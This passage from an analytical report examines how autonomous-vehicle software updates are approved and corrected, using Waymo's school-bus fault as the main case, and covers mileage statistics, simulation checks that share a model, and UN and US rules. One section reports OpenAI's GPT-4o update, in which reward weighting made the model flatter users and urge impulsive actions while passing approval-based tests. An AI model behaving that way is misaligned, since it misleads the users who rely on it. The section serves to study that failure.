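The reviewers weigh the twelve results together by judgement rather than with a formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up such different kinds of risk into one number. One poor result seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked some deployments and led Waymo to restrict others.

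One release shows why judgement is necessary. In scenarios where pedestrians crossed in front of the car, the candidate had more simulated collisions than the previous version. The engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. The change had also altered when the reference driver began to react, and the candidate had only one more collision than that driver. The engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious, noted that it still met the criterion, and did no further testing. Their explanation is plausible, and a rule that rejected any increase in collisions would have kept the version that passed closer to pedestrians. But the case also shows that approval can depend heavily on how people interpret a bad result.

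When the board approves a release, it also decides which roads and weather the software may handle, how gradually the fleet receives it, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. If the evidence about dense fog is limited, for instance, the board can approve the software but exclude dense fog.

Everyone in this process works for Waymo, including those who check it. A separate team, led by certified safety experts, writes the safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Another internal reviewer then looks for bias. This separation can expose a specialist who overrates their own test, but everyone involved still has an employer that loses money when a release is late. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the wider standards, which favour a company with years of testing and driving data, as Axios' *Waymo says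 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) pointed out. Approval by an outside authority, where the law requires it, is a separate step.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

The most convincing evidence for a release would be a long record of that version driving on real roads without serious harm. For the rarest events, no new version can have one. Suppose that such events happen independently, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

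P(no events) = e^(−rn)

The highest rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the rate is below one event per 100 million miles, the fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without an event. If it drove 2 million miles a week, for example, that would take 150 weeks, or nearly three years, with no change to the software.

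A good version could easily fail this test. If its true rate were half the limit, it would average 1.5 events in 300 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. After one event, the fleet would have to drive about 474 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Frequent releases make such evidence even harder to get. If the same fleet received new software every six weeks, each version would drive 12 million miles, and driving them with no events would show only that the version's rate was below 25 per 100 million miles. By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, over many versions. Even if one version had driven all of those miles without an event, the upper bound on its rate would still be 1.5 per 100 million miles.

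Common events are much easier to measure. Three million miles without an event, or a week and a half of driving at the same pace, would show a rate below one per million miles. Fleet data can soon show that a release has made minor scrapes more frequent, but not that it has slightly raised the risk of death. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues therefore described approval as a prediction that later driving confirms or contradicts. They expected it to take years to reach high confidence about crash outcomes.

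A company can release a version before it has that confidence if it limits the mileage. If the version could have as many as 25 events per 100 million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of events at or below 0.25. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version of this idea, "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at a small scale supports predictions about the next stage. But a new release interrupts the process unless the old version's miles still count.

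### When old miles count for new software

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, propose addressing the same shortage of miles by using what engineers know before road testing begins. Their method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a few beliefs about the system, such as how likely it is to meet a certain standard. To guard against optimism, the calculation then assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

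*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to a software change. In its example, the goal is to show with 95% confidence that the fatality rate is at most 1.09 per 100 million miles. The simple formula would require about 275 million fatality-free miles. With the example's prior beliefs, 69 million are enough for version A. How many more miles version B needs depends on φ, the assessor's confidence that B is at least as safe as A.

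| Confidence that B is no less safe than A (φ) | Further fatality-free miles for B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

At 80% confidence that B is no worse than A, B needs more than twice the miles that A needed, even though A has already driven 69 million. The assessor might as well ignore A's record and start again. This odd result arises because the method is pessimistic: if there is a one-in-five chance that B is worse, B could be much worse.

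This makes φ the crucial number, and road data can't supply it. To be 99% sure that B causes no more deaths than A, an assessor would already need to know something about B's rate of very rare events, which is the information they lack. The confidence has to come from understanding the change. It is easier to justify if engineers have altered one readable rule that can only make the car slow down sooner. Retraining a neural network can change its response to almost any scene, and nobody can read the new weights to find out which responses have changed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that using data from earlier versions to support a reliability claim is probably infeasible for software built by machine learning.

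According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo does use records from earlier approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant". Engineers can judge relevance by running both versions on the same recordings. The old record has some bearing on the new software where the two behave alike, and any differences show engineers what to examine. This comparison gives good evidence about ordinary driving, but the rare scenes that matter most for φ are mostly absent from the recordings. Carrying evidence over therefore seems reasonable for judging trends and common faults, but I would not rely on it to show that a retrained model has kept the same fatality rate.

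The same problem arises when the software stays fixed and its surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through an example in which the new city is somewhat easier than the old one, with hazardous scenarios making up 9% of the total instead of 14%. Even so, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old city could replace only about 120 in the new one. The inputs were chosen for illustration, and a different pair of cities would give a different ratio.

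### What simulation can replace

A candidate version has driven few miles on the road, so much of the evidence for approving it has to come from simulation. Webb and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, engineers rerun old recordings with the new software in control. This covers many miles quickly, but the people in the recordings were reacting to a different driver, so the simulator must estimate how they would have reacted to the candidate. In the second, the candidate drives on public roads with a trained operator on board. If the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the candidate had kept driving. This method is more credible because the candidate does most of the driving on real roads, although the moments closest to a crash are still simulated.

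Simulated miles don't count toward the n in the 3/n rule for real roads, even if there are billions of them. They can give a very precise crash rate for the simulator, but they can't show how far that rate is from the real one. If a tenth of the real danger comes from situations the simulator never produces, running it ten times longer will not reveal that tenth.

Waymo checks its simulator on a closed track. For each launch of driverless service covered by the 2022 paper, staff repeated about 70 scenarios with the same candidate software, using soft mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator had to predict at least as many collisions as happened on the track. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, so that the simulation did not exaggerate the car's braking. These checks are useful but cover a small part of a 13,000-scenario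 evaluation and leave out high-speed crashes between vehicles, which would be too dangerous to stage.

Road testing also revealed cases missing from the scenario list. Reviewers examined 419 simulated collisions that followed an operator's takeover and involved a conflict caused by another road user. The list did not cover 106 of them (25%), a large gap for a list built from crash records, driving studies and years of testing. In 46 of the uncovered cases, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way the designers had not anticipated. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases, but the size of the gap is a good reason to keep comparing the list with real roads.

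### How independent the checks are

Because Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic share a foundation model, they may also share errors. To take invented numbers, suppose the Driver mishandles one situation in 1,000 and the Critic misses one mistake in 100. If their errors are independent, one situation in 100,000 contains a mistake that the Critic misses. If the shared model makes the Critic miss half of the Driver's mistakes, the figure is one in 2,000, fifty times as many. Waymo's public accounts of the three models don't include a measure of how much their errors actually overlap.

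A blind spot shared by the Driver and the Critic is less likely to hide a crash in a simulated scene than in a recording from the road. In a simulation, the software sets the pedestrian's position. If the Driver fails to recognise the pedestrian and hits them, the program can detect the contact from their positions, even if the Critic would also have missed the pedestrian. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests count contacts, so a shared blind spot would not by itself hide a crash there. In a road recording, the pedestrian's position is not set in advance, so the Critic must detect the pedestrian from the sensor data.

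Shared errors could still affect which scenes the Simulator produces and how realistic they look. Waymo has since built a new scene generator, the Waymo World Model, on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which gives the Simulator knowledge from a large and varied collection of videos beyond Waymo's own driving. The generator can produce events that the fleet has never recorded, such as a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex in one published example. This doesn't guarantee realistic sensor data, because Genie 3 learned from flat video and Waymo had to train the generator further to produce lidar measurements. If a simulated feathered costume reflects laser light more clearly than a real one does, the test will be easier for the Driver than the same encounter on the street.

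Another check, the onboard validation layer, runs in the car itself. It compares every path the Driver proposes with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems", which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The interview includes no test results to support this claim, and several of Waymo's rivals are building such systems.

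Waymo calls the layer independent, and it is separate from the part of the Driver that generates paths. But it may not have separate information. Waymo wrote in 2025 that the foundation model produces signals for validating paths, and that the model's explicit representation of objects helps with safety checks in the car. If the layer relies on the same list of objects as the Driver, it can stop the car from passing too close to a pedestrian the software has detected, but it would have no basis for rejecting a path through a pedestrian the software has missed.

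The validation layer is also partly learned. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning, so it needs to be frozen and tested along with everything else. It would work best as a check on retraining if it stayed the same while the Driver changed, because each new version would then face the same limits. Waymo does not say in its posts whether it updates the two together or how often the layer overrides the Driver.

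Road testing has a stronger claim to independence, because an operator who takes over to avoid a pedestrian has seen that person directly, and a mannequin on a track is there whether or not any model recognises it. The published figures of 70 track scenarios and 419 reviewed events come from 2022 and concern the launch of a service in new areas, so they do not show how much road testing a routine update receives.

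Human review is independent only to the extent that the reviewers see evidence the models did not select. The criteria require people to examine a sample of rule violations and notable encounters with pedestrians. If the Critic picked those events, the sample will leave out any that it missed. Operators' takeovers, crash reports and riders' complaints reach the reviewers without passing through the Critic. Waymo has published the reviewers' roles and the questions they must answer, but the 2025 paper does not give the number of candidates they have rejected.

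## Finding and correcting faults after release

Some faults get past any release gate, so developers also need a way to find and correct them once a version is in use. They usually install a new version on a small part of the fleet first, monitor it, and extend it if nothing goes wrong. If something does go wrong, they can restrict where the version operates, go back to the previous one, or build and test a corrected one. They then have to check that the correction worked. This was the hardest part when Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025.

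### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from a fault because few cars have the new software when the fault first appears. It also lets engineers compare the old and new versions on the same streets in the same weeks. The chance that a stage misses a fault depends on how common the fault is, and engineers can calculate it with the earlier formula for a clean road record.

Traffic citations give a rough rate for the school-bus fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a twentieth of the fleet, driving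 100,000 miles in a week, would have had an 8% chance of receiving at least one citation.

Waymo's own monitoring also catches events that don't lead to a citation, so its real chances of catching the fault were better, but a fault that appears only near stopped school buses can easily get through the early stages of a rollout. Waymo released the faulty version on 20 August, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to it happened on 22 September.

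### Restricting, rolling back or replacing

Restricting use is often the quickest response because it needs no new weights, but it reduces the service the operator can provide. Waymo did this twice in 2026. Some of its cars would slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) records that Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still under development in May. In June, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its software could let cars enter closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

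Rolling back means reinstalling the previous version, so the developer must have kept that version and whatever code and maps it needs. A rollback removes only the faults that the new version introduced, and it also removes the new version's improvements. A corrected version can keep those improvements, but it is a new candidate and needs testing like any other. Engineers call an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule a hotfix.

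### The school-bus fault

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside such a bus, and then drove around its front. It passed close to students who were getting off and continued along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened its investigation on 17 October. Given how many miles the fleet drove, the agency thought other such incidents had very likely occurred.

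Waymo first said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving and kept the car from seeing the lights or the stop sign. According to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*, the company also said it had already updated its software.

Waymo's December recall report gives a different cause. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from obstructing "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until the August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the road. A test of the prediction change alone might well have missed this, because the harm came from the way the change interacted with an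 older feature.

The report's first known event also dates from 22 September, but in that case the car slowed to 5 mph before proceeding, and Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. This may be the Atlanta incident described differently, or another one on the same day.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with extended stop arms, and found the fault. The company's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the hotfix, a car gives priority to staying still for the bus over clearing the way. The Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 2 December, and Waymo reported it to NHTSA on 10 December. Although this was called a recall, no car went back to a workshop. Every affected car had received the hotfix more than three weeks before the filing,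 so some accounts date the correction to November and others to December.

Waymo did not restrict service in the meantime. On 20 November, Austin's school district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused, and a district spokesperson told Community Impact that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo held that its recent updates were sufficient.

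### Whether the fix worked

The district had its own evidence, which did not depend on a Waymo model detecting an error. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles. Staff at the camera company review the clips before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation.

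The cameras caught Waymo cars 19 times between 19 August and 14 November, according to Hoodline (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, and dates the last four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. With a violation on 1 December, the figures add up. Set against the progress of the hotfix, they look like this:

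| Period | State of the hotfix | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | Not yet installed | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Reaching the fleet in stages | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to 12 January 2026 | In every affected car | 5 |

Other reports give slightly different counts. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* counts at least 22 violations up to 19 December, and Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives 23 as of late January and nine in Atlanta since May 2025. Waymo's figure of 12 is lower because it includes only citations the company attributed to the recalled fault. It therefore leaves out at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations, some of which may have had another cause.

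The five violations in the middle row caused most of the early dispute. The district understood Waymo's 5 November letter to mean that software updates were in place, and took the next five violations as proof that the updates did not work. But the cars involved may not have received the hotfix yet. The violations are better evidence that Waymo reassured the district too soon than that the correction failed.

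The violations after 17 November are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's police chief in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). Soon afterwards, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes so the company could test two of its cars for four hours. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

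Waymo described the session as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was now examining whether its cars recognised the signals at all, which is a different problem from recognising them and driving on anyway. A hotfix can remove the cause that engineers found while another cause keeps producing the same failure. To confirm a correction, a developer therefore has to check that the diagnosed fault is gone and also measure how often cars still pass stopped buses.

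Austin's figures are too small to confirm or rule out Waymo's claim of "material improvement". The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the hotfix reached every car. It reported one more incident on 14 January, which makes six in the eight weeks after 17 November. If holidays left about six school weeks in that period, the old rate would have produced nine violations on average, and six or fewer about one time in five by chance.

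Waymo could settle the matter with its own data. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, and do so more safely than human drivers. The number of illegal passes per thousand encounters, before and after the hotfix, would test both claims. In its public statements, Waymo instead cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries, which is reassuring in general but doesn't show how often its cars pass school buses illegally.

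Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. That share means little without knowing how often Waymos and human drivers each met a stopped bus. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, instead compared Waymo with the people cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation. "The Waymos were not learning," he told The Texas Tribune (2026). His comparison is a little unfair because it treats a whole fleet as one driver, but it does describe a real drawback of fixed versions. A person who is fined can drive differently the next morning, while a fleet repeats its mistake until the next release changes every car at once.

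On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the hotfix was complete, and includes Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and that a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

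NHTSA places most of the incidents after the hotfix, but that doesn't necessarily mean the rate rose. The faulty version was in broad use for only about two months, and the period since is much longer. However, 19 of the 24 violations on Austin's published list came before 17 November. If most incidents came after that date, NHTSA must know of many later ones that are not on the list.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

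A software update alone would not have removed the cause of the 12 January violation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the violation and released a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), on 3 March. The board can recommend changes but not enforce them (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026).

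Just before eight in the morning, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a prompt to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. A vehicle behind it followed, and there was no crash.

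Up to that point the software had performed well. It had stopped the car when other drivers didn't and had referred an uncertain case to a person, whose mistaken answer then undid the precaution. The NTSB's account gives no reason for the mistake, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause for this or the other Austin incidents. It opened the investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

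The Safety Board, which approves the software, can decide how much a remote assistant's single answer should count, though it can't step in when a particular car stops in front of a particular bus. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or could keep the car still for as long as its cameras detect an extended stop arm. Either rule would sometimes hold up traffic behind a bus that had broken down. The people who approve a version have to weigh that trade-off, and they can test it beforehand with deliberately wrong answers.

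### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to correct a faulty update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. It had to act much faster in this case, and could do so because it still had the old version. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, a pattern known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the checks before release.

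OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. The effect of an extra signal depends on its weight:

total reward = a × (main score) + b × (user rating)

In an invented example, a candid answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.4, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.88 to 0.68. With b = 0.8, the flattering answer wins by 1.22 to 1.12, although the main score still favours candour. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal in a similar way, and that this signal had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so here too the harm may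 have come from a combination.

The candidate generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update and later called that "the wrong call".

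The release review failed in two ways. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The people who made the decision also had a warning, but gave it less weight than the metrics. Their procedure encouraged this, because the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and an odd personality was not formally a reason to stop one.

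The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared. One of its measures was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rating, the same kind of data that had just gone into the reward. If training makes a model better at winning approval, a test that counts approval will tend to pass it. In OpenAI's account, only the testers judged the model by a different standard. A short test also shows little about how flattery affects people over months, and in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

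OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm without changing the model's weights. On Monday OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

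OpenAI could remove the sycophancy by rolling GPT-4o back to its earlier weights, which still existed and which people had already used at scale. It did not need to retrain anything or know which of the combined changes had caused the problem. If GPT-4o had been continuously updating a single set of weights from user ratings, with no saved copy, OpenAI would have had to train the sycophancy out, probably without a clear record of how the model had behaved before.

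In its chronology, Waymo does not mention returning to the software it used before the August release, even though it says the behaviour first appeared with that release. It may have had good reasons not to roll back. By late October, doing so would have removed two months of other changes, perhaps including safety improvements, and the earlier software may have passed school buses for other reasons.

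OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers. The first promise matters most because it commits OpenAI to formally consider the testers' unease when deciding on a release.

### The cost of waiting

A slow correction leaves a known fault on the road, and a hurried one may not work. A simple model shows how the two costs compare. Suppose a fault causes r events a week, a correction takes t weeks to reach the fleet and works with probability p, and a failed correction means another round lasting C weeks. Then

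expected further events = r × [t + (1 − p) × C]

Waymo's first round took eight weeks, from the first known event on 22 September to the last installation on 17 November. If a failed correction adds another eight weeks (C = 8), an extra week of testing reduces the expected number of events if it raises the chance of success by more than 12.5 percentage points. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, a correction that arrives in two weeks with a 60% chance of working leads to 7.8 further violations on average, compared with 6.9 for one that arrives in three weeks with an 80% chance. The percentages are invented, and the model leaves out any new faults that a hurried correction might introduce. Counting them would strengthen the case for testing.

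The second round seems to have taken longer than the first. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, which suggests that citations continued for around four months after the hotfix reached every car. With C = 16, the extra week is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by just over six percentage points. A test with real school buses might have done that, but Waymo didn't hold one in Austin until December, after every car had the hotfix.

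Restricting service changes the calculation by lowering r while the engineers work. If Waymo had accepted the district's hours, its cars would have met few school buses in Austin, and each extra week of testing would have cost the company money instead of exposing children to the fault. But Waymo would have lost just over eight hours of service every school day, including both rush hours. Keeping the cars off only the streets with scheduled school bus stops during those hours might have cost less, provided the district shared its routes.

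## Which changes need a new approval by law

Waymo's own committee approved the school-bus hotfix, which didn't need government approval before it was sent to the cars. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, and for many medical devices in the United States, a developer must determine whether its existing approval covers a new version before releasing it. That depends largely on whether the authority approved one exact version, a described range of later versions, or the developer's process for making and checking them.

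### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for self-driving vehicles. It adopted two parallel documents because its members belong to two different treaties. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle model before sale and other participating countries accept its decision. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) contains the same technical requirements, but each country has to write them into its own law and may let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

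The June vote alone did not bind any carmaker. The United Nations (2026) circulated a draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July and gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives that month. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives "roughly one month", which is too early for this regulation.

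Each country in the treaty is expected to start bringing all or part of the GTR into national law, and must explain in writing if it finds that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The United States, China, Japan and the EU voted for the GTR, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. American developers will have no new duties under it until the US government makes a rule.

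Neither document covers driver assistance. An older UN regulation on driver assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, distinguishes them from automated driving by whether the driver may disengage. The new rules therefore cover a driverless taxi but not the version of Tesla's FSD that a person must supervise.

A manufacturer seeking approval must show that its system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human and creates no unreasonable risk. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, lists the evidence: a safety case, results from simulation, track and road tests, a safety management system covering the product's whole life, and reports of incidents after release. Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on this evidence than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail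 criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

That choice affects updates. If approval rested on a pass-or-fail test of one version, the authority would have to repeat the test for the next. An audit of how a company trains, tests and releases its software can remain valid through many versions. The safety case falls between the two, because its general argument may still hold after an update, but its test results describe the cars' previous software.

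### How a carmaker decides whether an update affects its approval

An older rule, UN Regulation 156, sets out a procedure for updating vehicle software in general. It requires a manufacturer to run a software update management system, which an authority assesses and certifies. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that it is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects any approved system. The manufacturer must record this assessment whatever the result. It can release the update if no approved system is affected, but otherwise it may need to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one.

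Software that matters to an approval carries an identification number, which an inspector can read from the car. The manufacturer must change that number when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different versions if the manufacturer has judged that the difference does not affect the approval.

The developer of the car that braked late for the pedestrian in the feathered costume might make two updates. The first extends the service to dense fog, which the original approval excluded. The developer has to go back to the authority because it never considered those conditions. The second retrains the detection network with more examples of people in costumes. This update sounds minor, and the roads, weather and requirements stay the same, but retraining may also have changed how the car responds to scenes that have nothing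 to do with costumes.

Whether the second update affects the approval is thus an empirical question, and the manufacturer produces the evidence. Even an honest manufacturer can get the answer wrong. Waymo's August 2025 release looked like an ordinary improvement to the software's predictions. A manufacturer that did not foresee how the release would interact with an older feature would have recorded that it did not change the car's compliance with traffic law.

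Authorities can notice a problem later by auditing the records or by comparing them with the incidents that the manufacturer must report once the version is in use. Both checks happen after the release, so in these cases the law relies on the company's own release gate to prevent harm and on the government to find out whether that gate works.

Governments are still deciding how much a system can change before it needs a new approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group behind the new rules listed "system updates and thresholds" among its subjects in May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group has requested a further mandate, under which it expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

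In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further towards approving the manufacturer's process. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, authorities would regulate AI in vehicles by auditing how a manufacturer handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors the results. They would not have to test the AI in each product separately or re-approve model updates.

The proposal is clearly attractive when the update is a repair. At Austin's recorded rate of 1.5 violations a week, a three-month wait for an official decision on the school-bus hotfix would have meant about 20 more violations. But a sound process can still release a bad version. An auditor who finds that a company has a test plan, a safety board and all the required signatures has learned little about whether the board ever rejects a version. The audit would be much more useful if the auditor also saw the rejected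 versions, the reasons for rejecting them, and the faults later found in versions that passed.

### Learning inside the vehicle

These procedures assume that somebody has a new version to assess. A car that changed its own weights between journeys would give the manufacturer no point at which to assess one. Before May 2021, a speaker at the UN working party on automated vehicles listed continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the whole fleet, among the issues that regulation still had to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

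The distinction between the vehicle and the fleet matters because cars can pool their evidence only if they run the same software. In a week and a half, a fleet like Waymo's can drive the three million miles needed to rule out an event rate of one per million miles or higher. If every car has its own weights, each has to drive those miles itself. At about 650 miles a week, the average for Waymo's cars in late 2025, that would take almost 90 years, and the car's weights would have to stay fixed throughout.

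The alternative has had support in the same forum. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the working party discussed a position paper on AI, an expert from the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, praised the paper's account of good practice in "software development, testing, freezing and deployment". Waymo follows this sequence with its candidates.

The published summaries of the 2026 rules don't make clear whether the rules prohibit learning in the vehicle or only assume a fixed version of the system. NHTSA, UN News and Gardner describe duties to manage safety, test the system, argue for its safety and monitor it, but none of them lists a separate ban on learning. The drafters did deal with AI in some form, since GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2025) lists a proposal by the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers to clarify a "statement on use of artificial intelligence". The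 difference matters in law because a prohibition would rule out even a small, well-tested adaptation, whereas if the rules only assume a fixed version, a manufacturer could try to show that the assumption need not hold for its system.

That would be hard to show under the existing procedures. A safety case for a learning car would have to cover every set of weights the car might reach, not just the set that engineers tested. The identification number required by Regulation 156 would also become unreliable, because the car could display the number of an assessed version while running weights that nobody had assessed. A manufacturer could avoid part of the problem by letting the car adapt only something narrow, such as its estimate of brake wear, and proving that no value of that estimate can make it brake too late.

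### American cars have no approval to reopen

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most of the industry, wrote to NHTSA that the American system has no government review before deployment, and that the agency lacks the legal authority and technical staff to run one. So there is no federal approval that could lapse when the software changes. NHTSA investigates afterwards and can press for a recall, as it did with the school buses.

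The Alliance supported the GTR but asked NHTSA not to adopt this kind of review along with it. One of its objections was that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow down manufacturers that improve their systems continuously. It also wanted manufacturers to be able to make small adjustments to a system's operating conditions without full recertification, and it saw no practicable way to regulate a different software version for every state's traffic laws.

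The complaint about paperwork is only partly convincing. Keeping records slows a release, but Uber's engineers kept detailed ones anyway to trace faults, and a regulator could ask for much of the same material. The Alliance is more convincing when it says that no country can yet assess a safety case in the depth envisaged in the GTR. Waymo's collision tests alone involve more than 13,000 scenarios and proprietary scoring, so an official who cannot rerun them has to take much on trust.

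The Alliance also objected that "a competent and careful human driver" is not a measurable standard. When a manufacturer updates version A to version B, it cannot show how much of A's safety margin B has lost unless it can show precisely how far A exceeded the standard. Comparing the two versions on the same scenarios partly solves this, but if each version is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, a series of acceptable comparisons can end below the standard.

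Gardner describes a middle course in Britain, where the UN rules are likely to inform technical approval and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a national system of authorisation, operator licensing and supervision of vehicles in use. A company there may have to check a significant update against more than one permission.

### Approving medical changes in advance

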